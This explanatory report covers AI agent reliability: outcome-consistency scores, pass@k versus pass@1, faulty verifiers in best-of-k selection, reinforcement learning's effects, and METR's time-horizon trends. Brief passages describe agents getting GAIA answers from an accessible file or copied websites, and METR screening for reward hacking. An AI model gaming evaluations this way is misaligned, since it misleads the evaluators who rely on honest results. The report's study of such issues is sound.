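Here p is the observed success rate across five attempts. A task scores 1 if all five attempts succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if they split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two. An early version of the formula gave zero to every task with mixed results. Rabanser's team corrected it after four readers pointed out the mistake, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's public results page.

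The formula measures how consistently an agent gets the same outcome on repeated attempts at a task, so an agent that fails everything gets a perfect score. An agent that improves from failing nearly every task to solving half of them may become less consistent, because there are now more tasks that it sometimes solves and sometimes fails. The tracker's results fit this pattern. The least accurate agent, at 16.7%, scores 0.80 on outcome consistency. An agent with 50.3% accuracy scores 0.55, and the four most accurate agents, at 75% to 80%, score between 0.81 and 0.87.

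The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness, and outcome consistency makes up only one ninth of it. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average could hide rare disasters. Robustness makes up a third of the score, but 12 of the 15 agents already score at least 0.92 out of 1 on it, so most have little room to improve there.

Predictability counts for another third and depends partly on accuracy. It is 1 minus the average squared difference between the agent's stated confidence and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. An agent that always claimed 100% confidence would have a predictability score equal to its accuracy. Predictability rises from 0.43 for the least accurate agent to 0.84 for the agent with the highest overall reliability, a much larger improvement than in consistency.

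These choices make the lag look larger than it is. The least accurate agent has an accuracy of 16.7% and an overall reliability of 0.69, while the most reliable agent has an accuracy of 74.6% and a reliability of 0.87. On a chart, the rise in reliability looks small beside the rise in accuracy, but reliability starts much nearer its maximum. The rise in reliability covers 58% of the distance from the lower score to a perfect one, and the rise in accuracy covers 70%. Across all 15 agents, the two scores have a correlation of about 0.92, so the more accurate agents are generally more reliable too.

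The evidence also comes from only two benchmarks, each with a single scaffold. One is GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The other is τ-bench, from which the team kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. Each remaining task is therefore worth almost 4 percentage points of accuracy. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

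Agents in the GAIA set-up could also find the correct answers in a file they had access to, or on websites that had copied the benchmark. Princeton reports that the team closed these loopholes for the final version of the study. Results from the earlier version may overstate what the agents could do without the answers.

The final version also added the newer models GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. These results support the original finding for models up to mid-2026, at least on open-ended tasks like GAIA's.

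The tracker does not include Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, the two most consistent models in Thinkingbox. On that benchmark, Astra solved 103 more tasks on all 20 attempts than GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, even though its pass@1 was 7 points lower. The trend was not steady, since GPT-5.6-sol, released between them, solved fewer tasks on all 20 attempts than either. Still, Astra and Opus 5 count against any general rule that reliability must trail accuracy. Part of Astra's consistency comes from failing the same tasks every time, which would raise its score under (2p − 1)² but does not raise its pass^20.

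### Changing the question

Repeated runs measure how much an agent's results vary on an identical task, but in ordinary use people phrase similar requests in different ways. Thinkingbox captures a little of this variation in phrasing because the simulated user's later replies differ in wording, though the opening request is the same every time.

Rabanser and colleagues tested the effect of wording by giving each agent five paraphrases of every task. The four most accurate agents kept between 84% and 90% of their original accuracy. Most of the agents lost less accuracy from tool failures. When the researchers made tools fail at random with a probability of 20%, 12 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy.

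*Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tests models on elementary tasks, some of which include material other than text. The tasks are much simpler than the long work that agents do in the other studies. A model attempts each task four times and also attempts close variants of it. Under one measure, "family pass^4", the model gets credit only if it is right across both the repeated attempts and the variants.

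A single attempt can make a model look nearly perfect on tasks this easy. But a model with an independent 97% chance of answering correctly on each attempt would get eight in a row right only 78% of the time, whether those were eight attempts at one task or four at each of two variants. A low family pass^4 therefore does not by itself show that a model has trouble with the variants. An evaluator would also need to know how the model does on the same number of attempts at the original task.

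## Turning occasional success into dependable success

An agent that solves a task in one attempt out of ten can become more dependable in two ways. Its operator can run it many times and select a successful attempt, or its developer can train the model so that more attempts succeed. Selection costs extra on every task and requires a way to recognise success. Training is a large one-off expense that raises pass@1 for everyone who uses the model afterwards. Researchers disagree about whether training gives a model new abilities or only makes its existing ones more dependable.

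### Selecting a successful attempt

To select at run time, the operator runs k attempts at the same task, each in its own copy of the environment so that one attempt's mistakes cannot affect another. A verifier checks the results, and the operator keeps one attempt and discards the rest. If the verifier is never wrong, the system succeeds whenever at least one attempt does, so its success rate equals pass@k.

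A proof checker comes closest to this ideal. Mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program then checks whether every step follows from the rules. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, by Burnham, describes a benchmark of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all written in Lean and unsolved as of August 2026. An AI system can keep trying until its budget runs out, because the checker automatically rejects wrong proofs. Someone still has to make sure that the formal statement means the same as the original problem.

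Unit tests are less reliable, because they try a program on a limited number of inputs. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) gives the example of a function that should return the positive numbers in a list. One model's solution also converted decimals to whole numbers, but it passed because the lists in the tests contained only whole numbers.

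### What a faulty verifier does

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of solving a task and makes up to 20 attempts. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. Suppose also that the verifier accepts every correct attempt but accepts 10% of failures too, and that the operator uses the first attempt that passes. Each attempt has a 10% chance of being correct and passing, and a 9% chance (0.9 × 0.1) of being wrong and passing, so 9 in 19 passing attempts are wrong. At least one of the 20 attempts almost always passes, so the operator ends up with a wrong result 47% of the time.

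| Share of failures the verifier accepts | Correct result | Wrong result | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88% | 0% | 12% |
| 1% | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| 10% | 52% | 47% | 1% |

More attempts would hardly help. If f is the share of failures that the verifier accepts, the chance that an accepted result is correct is:

p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

This is 53% in the example, regardless of k. A better verifier helps much more than a larger k, as the second row of the table shows.

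The same verifier gives worse results on harder tasks. If p is 1% instead of 10%, the operator gets a correct result 8% of the time and a wrong one 82% of the time. The calculation assumes that the verifier's mistakes are random, but a set of tests that misses a particular bug will miss it on every attempt. The verifier may therefore catch every failure on some tasks and repeatedly accept the same wrong answer on others.

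An operator who stops at the first accepted attempt makes 8.8 attempts on average with the perfect verifier and 5.2 with the one that accepts 10% of failures. The faulty verifier lowers the average only because it sometimes ends the search by accepting a wrong result. With either verifier, the operator pays for an average of ten attempts per correct result. Running all 20 attempts at once saves time but raises that average to about 23 with the perfect verifier. Checking the attempts costs extra. A person who needs 15 minutes per attempt would spend more than two hours checking 8.8 of them.

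Stroebl and colleagues measured these effects on the 164 programming problems from the original Codex paper. They used the problems' own tests as the verifier, then checked the accepted programs with a much larger set of hidden tests. Accepted programs from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often than those from stronger models. As a result, many of the weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. Wrong programs also made up a growing share of the results as k increased, because the models solved the easy problems early and the remaining attempts went to hard ones.

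The team then gave each correct program one point and deducted points for each wrong one. With a deduction of four points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four of the Llama and Code Llama models they plotted. With a large enough deduction, it was best not to use the model at all. In the example above, that happens once the deduction for a wrong result is more than about 1.1 times the credit for a correct one. The models in the study are old, but the limit applies to any model whose verifier accepts some failures.

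### Votes, scores and human judges

When no tests are available, an operator can use majority voting, also called self-consistency, in which a model answers the same question many times and the system returns the most common answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites an early result in which voting over 40 attempts raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on school mathematics from 56.5% to 74.4%. Voting can work even when a model is right only 30% of the time, if its wrong answers are spread over many different values.

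When a question has only two possible answers, majority voting makes the model's more common answer even more common. With 21 independent votes, a model that is right 60% of the time on a question reaches 83%, while one that is right 40% of the time falls to 17%. Voting therefore makes an agent more consistent, but it also makes the agent wrong more often on tasks it already gets wrong most of the time.

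Wrong answers are often less scattered than majority voting requires. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared models with their reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on. Giving more weight to confident answers did not solve the problem, as none of 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark did significantly better than a plain majority vote.

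Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models answered multiple-choice questions, and at least one was right on 98.4% of them. The majority was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how much such correlation reduces the value of extra votes. If the correlation between any two voters' results is γ, n voters are worth about n/(1 + (n − 1)γ) independent ones. At γ = 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) estimates the effect for an agent with 80% accuracy, using the range of correlations between open models from different families. An unlimited number of voters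 would still leave between 21% and 90% of the single agent's errors, so the error rate would fall from 20% to between about 4% and 18%.

A second check can overrule the majority answer, but it may introduce new errors. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) counts "rescues", where the override corrects a wrong answer, separately from "regressions", where it replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. Two methods with similar gains in accuracy can cause different numbers of regressions, which matters to a user who depended on the answers that were already right.

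Voting also works poorly for most agent work, because two correct software patches rarely have the same text. Developers of coding agents often train a second model to score the attempts instead. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), one Qwen model made 16 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified. Choosing an attempt at random would have solved 22.6% of the tasks, while a perfect scorer, which always chose a correct attempt when there was one, would have solved 51.4%.

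Scoring models capture only part of that gain. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) used existing scoring models to choose among 32 attempts and gained 4.5 percentage points with its 32-billion-parameter agent and up to 7.9 points with smaller agents, still well short of pass@32. *SWE-World* (2026) did better by training a model to predict the tests' report. With eight attempts per task, this raised the share of solved tasks from 55.0% to 68.2%. Two older scoring models reached only 59% to 60% on the same agent's work, and one stopped improving after about five attempts.

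People still make the final check on research mathematics written in ordinary language. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI systems on unpublished research problems, brought together thirty experts for two days in October to grade five systems' answers to ten problems. GPT-6 Astra, queried once per problem, solved seven for a total of $36. ProofCouncil, a scaffold that runs the same model with much more computation, solved nine for $1,888. The two extra solutions cost more than $900 each, not counting the experts' time.

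### Attempts that change the world

All of these methods work only if the operator can discard the failures, which is impossible once an agent has sent an email or a bank transfer.

An operator can sometimes get around this by having the agent practise on a copy of the system and applying only the selected attempt to the real one. Another option is to check each step in advance, though predicting what an action will do is usually harder than inspecting the result. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) ranks a coding agent's candidate actions before the agent carries one out, and uses the scores to limit extra checking to the steps where it seems worthwhile. Retries are also less practical on long tasks because each one can take a lot of time and computing, as Milletarì and Kundu point out.

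### Training on tasks that a program can check

Like selection, reinforcement learning uses repeated attempts and a verifier, but it does so before anyone uses the model. In a common method called GRPO, the model attempts each training problem several times, often eight. The verifier scores each attempt 1 or 0. The training software then adjusts the model to make the text of above-average attempts more likely and the text of below-average ones less likely. After thousands of adjustments, the approaches behind the model's occasional successes become its usual ones.

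The method works only if the model already succeeds sometimes. If all eight attempts fail, each score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. At a success rate of 1%, about 8% of groups contain at least one success, so the model can occasionally learn from the problem. At a rate of one in a million, almost no groups contain a success, so the model almost never learns from it.

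In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether this process teaches a model anything new. They tested models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning problems before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models had a higher pass@1, but the original "base" models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 gradually fell.

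The success rates on individual problems explain the pattern. After training, more problems had success rates near 100%, but more also had a rate of zero. Training had made the model less like agent B in the earlier example, which solved every problem some of the time, and more like agent A, which always solved the same half. The base models' successes do not seem to be lucky guesses. Yue's team read the base model's solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that it solved less than 5% of the time. For 24 of those problems, at least one solution had valid reasoning.

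A later paper, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), examined 29 school mathematics problems that a model got right only after training. The problems counted as unsolved before training because the base model's most likely answer to each was wrong. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because its pass@1 on these problems was already 23.5%.

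### Why gains in pass@1 can cost pass@k

A model has one set of parameters for all tasks, so a change that helps on one task can hurt on another. In a simple example with four problems, one approach solves the first three and another solves only the fourth. A base model that picks each approach half the time has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@10 of 99.9%. If training makes it pick the first approach 99% of the time, pass@1 rises to 74.5%, but pass@10 falls to 77.4%, because the model now rarely tries the approach that solves the fourth problem.

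*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) proves a general version of this result. If each approach can solve some problems that no other approach can, then any training that raises pass@1 lowers the success rate on at least one problem. The base model overtakes the trained model at large k only if the success rate falls on the hardest problems, which happens when only approaches with below-average success can solve them.

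Liu concludes that reinforcement learning "cannot widen the reasoning frontier", but the theorem does not establish this for real models. It assumes that a model has a fixed list of approaches, each with a fixed chance of solving each problem, and that training changes only how often the model picks each one. The theorem does not cover a model that learns a new approach or gets better at an old one. Even under these assumptions, the loss disappears if one approach is at least as good as the others on every problem.

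### Evidence that training can raise both

Several results from 2026 conflict with a general rule that training raises pass@1 but lowers pass@k. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on mathematics with three methods, including GRPO. All three methods produced a higher pass@k than the base model's at every k up to 32.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@32 |
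|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 19.2% | 47.4% | 62.7% |
| GRPO | 42.6% | 61.4% | 69.4% |
| Best of the three methods | 46.6% | 66.2% | 73.9% |

The best method's lead over the base model shrinks from 27 points at k = 1 to 11 at k = 32. The base model could still overtake it at a higher k, since Yue and colleagues found that some base models overtook their trained versions only at k above 100.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) found gains in both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Its method finds the problems that a model rarely or never solves, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then uses reinforcement learning to make the new solutions dependable. The guidance adds information from outside the model, so this result is compatible with those of Yue and colleagues, who also found that a model trained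 on a stronger model's solutions outperformed its base model at every k.

Agents that use tools may have more to gain from reinforcement learning than models that answer in one go. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested a Qwen agent on questions that require two searches, where the second depends on the result of the first. With 64 attempts per question, the base agent solved 77 of 100 questions at least once and the trained agent solved 81. Zhai and colleagues conclude that training expanded what the agent could do, but the trained agent solved only five questions that the base agent did not, and it failed one that the base agent solved. That difference is not statistically significant, since McNemar's test gives (5 − 1)²/6 = 2.7, below the 5% threshold of 3.84. On mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, each agent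 solved three that the other did not.

There is stronger evidence that the kind of training matters. When Zhai and colleagues trained the same base agent to imitate expert solutions to the same 200 training problems, it solved only 73 of the questions. Nine questions were solvable only for the agent trained by reinforcement learning and one only for the imitator, a statistically significant difference (McNemar's χ² = 6.4).

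*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that trained agents stayed ahead of their base models as k increased on four interactive benchmarks. Placed in the same situation, the trained agent chose a better next action than the base agent only 47% of the time in a coding task and 43% of the time in a grid-navigation game. Its advantage appeared when the researchers inserted a wrong action, after which it chose the better next step about two thirds of the time. In the coding task, it went on to succeed in 38.5% of these cases, compared with 22.9% for the base agent.

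An agent that succeeds by recovering from errors needs time to do so, and its errors have to be reversible. Under a tight turn limit, the trained agents' lead shrank and sometimes disappeared. Zhu and colleagues warn that such an agent could be a poor choice for financial or database operations, where a wrong action may be permanent. Varying the turn limit during training reduced the problem.

The results also suggest why agents might differ from models that answer mathematics questions. The base model might well have chosen most of the trained agent's individual actions, but it was so unlikely to produce the whole successful sequence that no practical number of attempts would reveal its ability to do the task. Whether training has added an ability or made an existing one dependable therefore depends partly on how large a k the researchers can test.

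These experiments show that training can reduce pass@k at large k but does not have to. The models tested have at most 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and it is unknown how often the reduction occurs in the leading laboratories' much larger training runs.

### Training for pass@k directly

Developers can also train a model to maximize pass@k. The method in *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) bases the reward for a group of k attempts on the best one instead of the average. The model then loses little reward by trying an unusual approach in some of its attempts, so its output stays more varied.

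Such training can lower pass@1. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) explains why this happens even though a higher success rate on any single task raises both measures. Training for pass@k gives each task a weight of k(1 − p)^(k−1), where p is the model's success rate on that task. With k = 10, a task with a 5% success rate has a weight of 6.3, and one with a 50% success rate has a weight of 0.02. The model therefore learns almost entirely from tasks it rarely solves. If the changes that help on those tasks hurt on the others, pass@1 can fall while pass@k rises. This leaves users worse off if they have no verifier or can make only one attempt.

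The trade-off can be avoided. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combined the training signals for many values of k and achieved a higher pass@1 than a standard method that trains for pass@1 alone.

### Pass@k as an early warning

If training turns occasional successes into dependable ones, an agent's current pass@k should help forecast its pass@1 after further training. An evaluator looking for dangerous abilities would then have some warning before an agent became reliable at them.

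*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence. The team trained hundreds of models on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning, to find which early measurements best predicted final pass@1 on seven mathematics benchmarks. In one set of Llama models, pass@1 before reinforcement learning explained only 43% of the variation in pass@1 afterwards. Pass@k at large k and a measure of how well the model predicted unseen examples were considerably better predictors. In the best cases, using them raised the share of explained variation by 50 percentage points.

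This supports using pass@k to compare versions of one model before they go through the same training, but not to predict how high pass@1 will rise. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, the trained models' pass@1 stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. In the table above, the best training method raised pass@1 to about the level of the base model's pass@8.

A high pass@20 in one model does not guarantee a higher pass@1 in the next. On the Thinkingbox office tasks, GPT-5.4 had a high pass@20, but the later GPT-6 Astra had a lower pass@1 than GPT-5.4.

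For early warning, the more serious error is to treat an absence of successes as reassurance. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, examined 290 difficult mathematics problems whose answers are almost impossible to guess. GPT-5 solved 29% of them in a single run and 46% at least once in 32 runs. All the available models together had solved 57%, and Epoch AI estimated that unlimited runs of those models would solve less than 70%. Epoch AI also gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and every attempt failed.

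Epoch AI's estimate applied only to the models of the time, and later models far exceeded it on even harder problems. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a test on the benchmark's hardest level, GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the problems in one run and 17% in at least one of two runs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the same level. Two runs are too few to show what GPT-5 Pro could occasionally do, but the figures illustrate how quickly models can gain abilities that earlier tests gave little sign of. New models differ from their predecessors in more than the last stage of training, so they can succeed on tasks where their predecessors had no successes to reinforce.

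An evaluator should therefore treat a rare success as a reason to expect dependable success soon, once someone has ruled out a lucky guess or a verifier error. A long run of failures is much weaker evidence, because it may reflect the instructions, as it did for Astra on the quality-control tasks, and it applies only to the model that produced it.

Epoch AI also proposed a way to measure how much warning pass@k gives. When a new model scores higher, evaluators can count how many of its gains are on problems that earlier models had solved at least once, and how many are on problems that no model had solved. If most are on previously solved problems, pass@k would have given a warning. Evaluators can make this comparison only if they keep the results of every attempt at every problem.

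## Time horizons and their rise

Once agents solve nearly all of a benchmark, as GPT-6 Astra has with the hardest level of FrontierMath, it is little use for comparing them. The time horizon avoids this problem in principle, because it measures tasks by how long they take people, and there is always a longer task. METR's 50% time horizon for the best model it has tested rose from about two seconds in 2019 to about a working week in November 2026. The 80% horizon has usually been between a sixth and a quarter as long.

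### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts by timing people on tasks from its Time Horizon 1.1 suite. The suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. Each task typically has about four human attempts (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). METR discards the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.

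Before testing an agent, METR's staff choose a scaffold and fix any spurious failures on a separate, smaller set of tasks. The agent then makes six attempts at each task in the main set. The staff then look for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score without doing the work as intended. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious attempts, and several people review them and correct the scores. The staff also check that the agent had enough tokens to finish. The process takes at least one or two weeks per model.

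METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here t is the human time in minutes and p is the agent's average success rate on tasks of that length, so the curve describes pass@1. The left-hand side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. The constant α reflects the agent's overall ability, and β is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. Because related tasks tend to have similar results, METR gives less weight to each task in a large family. Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any success rate q:

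horizon at q = 2^((α − log(q / (1 − q))) / β)

For example, METR originally estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. The log-odds are 0 at 50% and 1.39 at 80%, where the odds are four to one. The two lengths, 137 and 25 minutes, are 2.45 doublings apart, so β is 1.39/2.45, or about 0.565, and α is about 4.01. For a one-hour task, log₂(60) is 5.91, so the log-odds are 4.01 − 0.565 × 5.91 = 0.67, which is a 66% chance of success. The same calculation gives 26% for an eight-hour task.

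METR estimates the uncertainty by repeating the fit on random resamples of the task families, tasks and attempts. For GPT-5, this gave a 95% interval of 1 to 4.5 hours for the 50% horizon and 8 to 65 minutes for the 80% horizon. These intervals include uncertainty from the choice of tasks, so two agents that attempted the same tasks can differ by more than chance even if their intervals overlap.

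### What a time horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, not to how long the agent works. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write code in one go and look up less. An agent can also run for much longer than its horizon. In the discussion under tdko's post, a commenter questioned Anthropic's claim that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do 30 hours of continuous software engineering, given that METR had put the model's 50% horizon at 1 hour 53 minutes. But the 30 hours is running time, and a slow enough program could run that long without achieving anything.

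An agent cannot lengthen its horizon by doing many short tasks. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share the work. A long task in METR's sense is one whose parts depend on each other, such as debugging a complex system where each fix reveals a new fault.

A horizon of eight hours would not mean that an agent could do a day's work in most jobs. METR times people who are new to each project, like freelancers or new employees, and experienced staff would probably finish sooner. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs involve other people and goals that a program cannot check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their success rates dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole. It expects horizons to differ by several orders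 of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are far longer than those in OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work.

### How fast the horizon has grown

In its first results, in March 2025, METR estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) reported that the time a task takes humans strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it. An exponential curve fitted the trend in horizons much better than a straight line, and better than a hyperbolic curve, which would rise to infinity by a fixed date.

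There were already signs of faster growth. METR's original report suggested that the horizon might have begun doubling every three to five months in 2024, but *METR time horizons now 10x year* notes that only six data points supported this. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) estimated doubling times of 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically.

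In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the task suite from 170 to 228 tasks by adding 73 and removing 15. It also revised 53 tasks. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also switched to different testing software and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table compares the doubling times from the two suites with the latest figure, from November 2026.

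| Task suite | Models | Doubling time of the 50% horizon | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time Horizon 1.0 | since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.0 | since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.0 | since 2024 | 109 days | 10-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 update | recent | about 3.6 months | 10-fold |

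The doubling time depends heavily on the starting year and also on the tasks. Switching to the new suite lowered the horizon of GPT-4's November 2023 version from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes and raised GPT-5's from 138 to 214 minutes, the largest changes in each direction. Based on those two models alone, the doubling time would be 159 days with the old tasks and 109 with the new ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different things.

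The new suite soon became too easy as well. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, two and a half months after Opus 4.5, whose horizon was about five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper bound was more than 12 times the lower bound, compared with about four times for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

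The interval widens because METR needs failures as well as successes to locate the point where an agent's success rate falls to 50%. When an agent solves most of the longest tasks at least sometimes, the estimate of that point depends on a few of those tasks or on extrapolation beyond them. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May, it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

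Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. By early March, Cotra thought that forecast was much too low. Opus 4.6 had already reached half the predicted length, and other agents had completed some very well-specified projects that would take a person weeks or months, such as writing a C compiler.

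METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), uses a new suite that includes much longer tasks and some that require judgment. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would rise from 12 hours to 40 in a little over six months.

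The growth rate is only roughly comparable with earlier ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the original doubling time as four months, but METR's first estimate was seven. Four months is close to the January 2026 estimate for models since 2023. The latest doubling time is longer than the 89 days that METR estimated in January for models since 2024, but this does not show that progress has slowed, because the tasks and models are different. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounted for a large share of spending on computing. The November figure shows no clear sign of one.

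### The gap between 50% and 80%

The table gives METR's 50% and 80% horizons for six models. The first five rows use the original task suite. The last row uses Time Horizon 1.1 and gives METR's first estimates for Opus 4.6, from February 2026. A later correction lowered its 50% horizon to about 12 hours.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36 seconds | 10 seconds | 3.6 |
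| GPT-4 | 5 minutes | 1 minute | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 80 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.0 |
| o3 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.5 hours | 63 minutes | 14 |

Up to GPT-5, the two horizons rose at almost the same rate. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5, the 50% horizon doubled 7.8 times and the 80% horizon doubled 7.2 times. The ratios of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon are all above 3.1, the value expected if an agent had the same chance of making a fatal error in every minute of a task.

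A constant ratio means that the 80% horizon reaches any given length a fixed number of doublings after the 50% horizon does. With a ratio of five, the delay is 2.3 doublings, which would be about 16 months if the horizon doubled every seven months and about eight months at the rate in the November update. At the faster rate, tasks that the best agent completes half the time would be within the 80% horizon of the best agent eight months later.

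Opus 4.6 does not fit this pattern. Even with the corrected 50% horizon of 12 hours, the ratio of its 50% horizon to its 80% horizon would be above ten unless the correction also raised the 80% horizon. Its success rate may fall more gradually with task length than those of earlier models, but the shortage of long tasks makes this hard to establish. A gradual decline also makes the 50% horizon harder to measure. An error of 10 percentage points in the success rate near the 50% point changes the horizon by a factor of about 1.6 with GPT-5's slope, and about 2.2 with the slope implied by the February figures for Opus 4.6.

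There is some statistical evidence for a constant ratio. In a 2026 research note for METR, Barry fitted curves with one value of β for all models rather than one for each, which forces the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons to be constant. Barry found that this simpler version better predicted results left out of the fit. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison and found that the simpler version did better on 11 of 12 measures. Differences between the models' slopes, including the one for Opus 4.6, may therefore be mostly noise. The slopes could still differ, since a simpler formula can also predict better when the data are too sparse to estimate small differences.

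There is indirect evidence about the 80% horizon in late 2026. Naam converted models' scores on an index of many benchmarks into METR-style 80% horizons, which were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives those internal horizons as 16 and 9 minutes, so the converted horizons are about nine and six hours. These would be roughly a fifth of a working week, similar to the earlier ratios, but they come from a conversion formula rather than attempts at METR's tasks.

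Forecasts can look very different depending on which horizon they use. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in 2025, included a graph in which the 80% horizon reached four hours by the end of that year. In August 2025, tdko argued that GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes was strong evidence against this curve. One of the forecasters replied that the graph showed a simplified version of their model and that GPT-5 did not strongly contradict the original. In METR's February 2026 estimates, the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 was still only about an hour, though its 50% horizon was well over four hours.

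An 80% horizon is also weaker evidence of reliability than it sounds, because it is an average across tasks. An agent's pass^6 at that length could be as high as 80%, if it always solves the same four fifths of tasks, or as low as 26%, if it has an 80% chance on each. METR's data for GPT-5 fall between these extremes, as described earlier.

Cotra reports that, of 19 software tasks METR expected to take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 (74%) at least some of the time but only four (21%) reliably. The percentages are rough because there were so few tasks, but a 50% horizon of 12 hours does not show this gap between potential and reliable capability.

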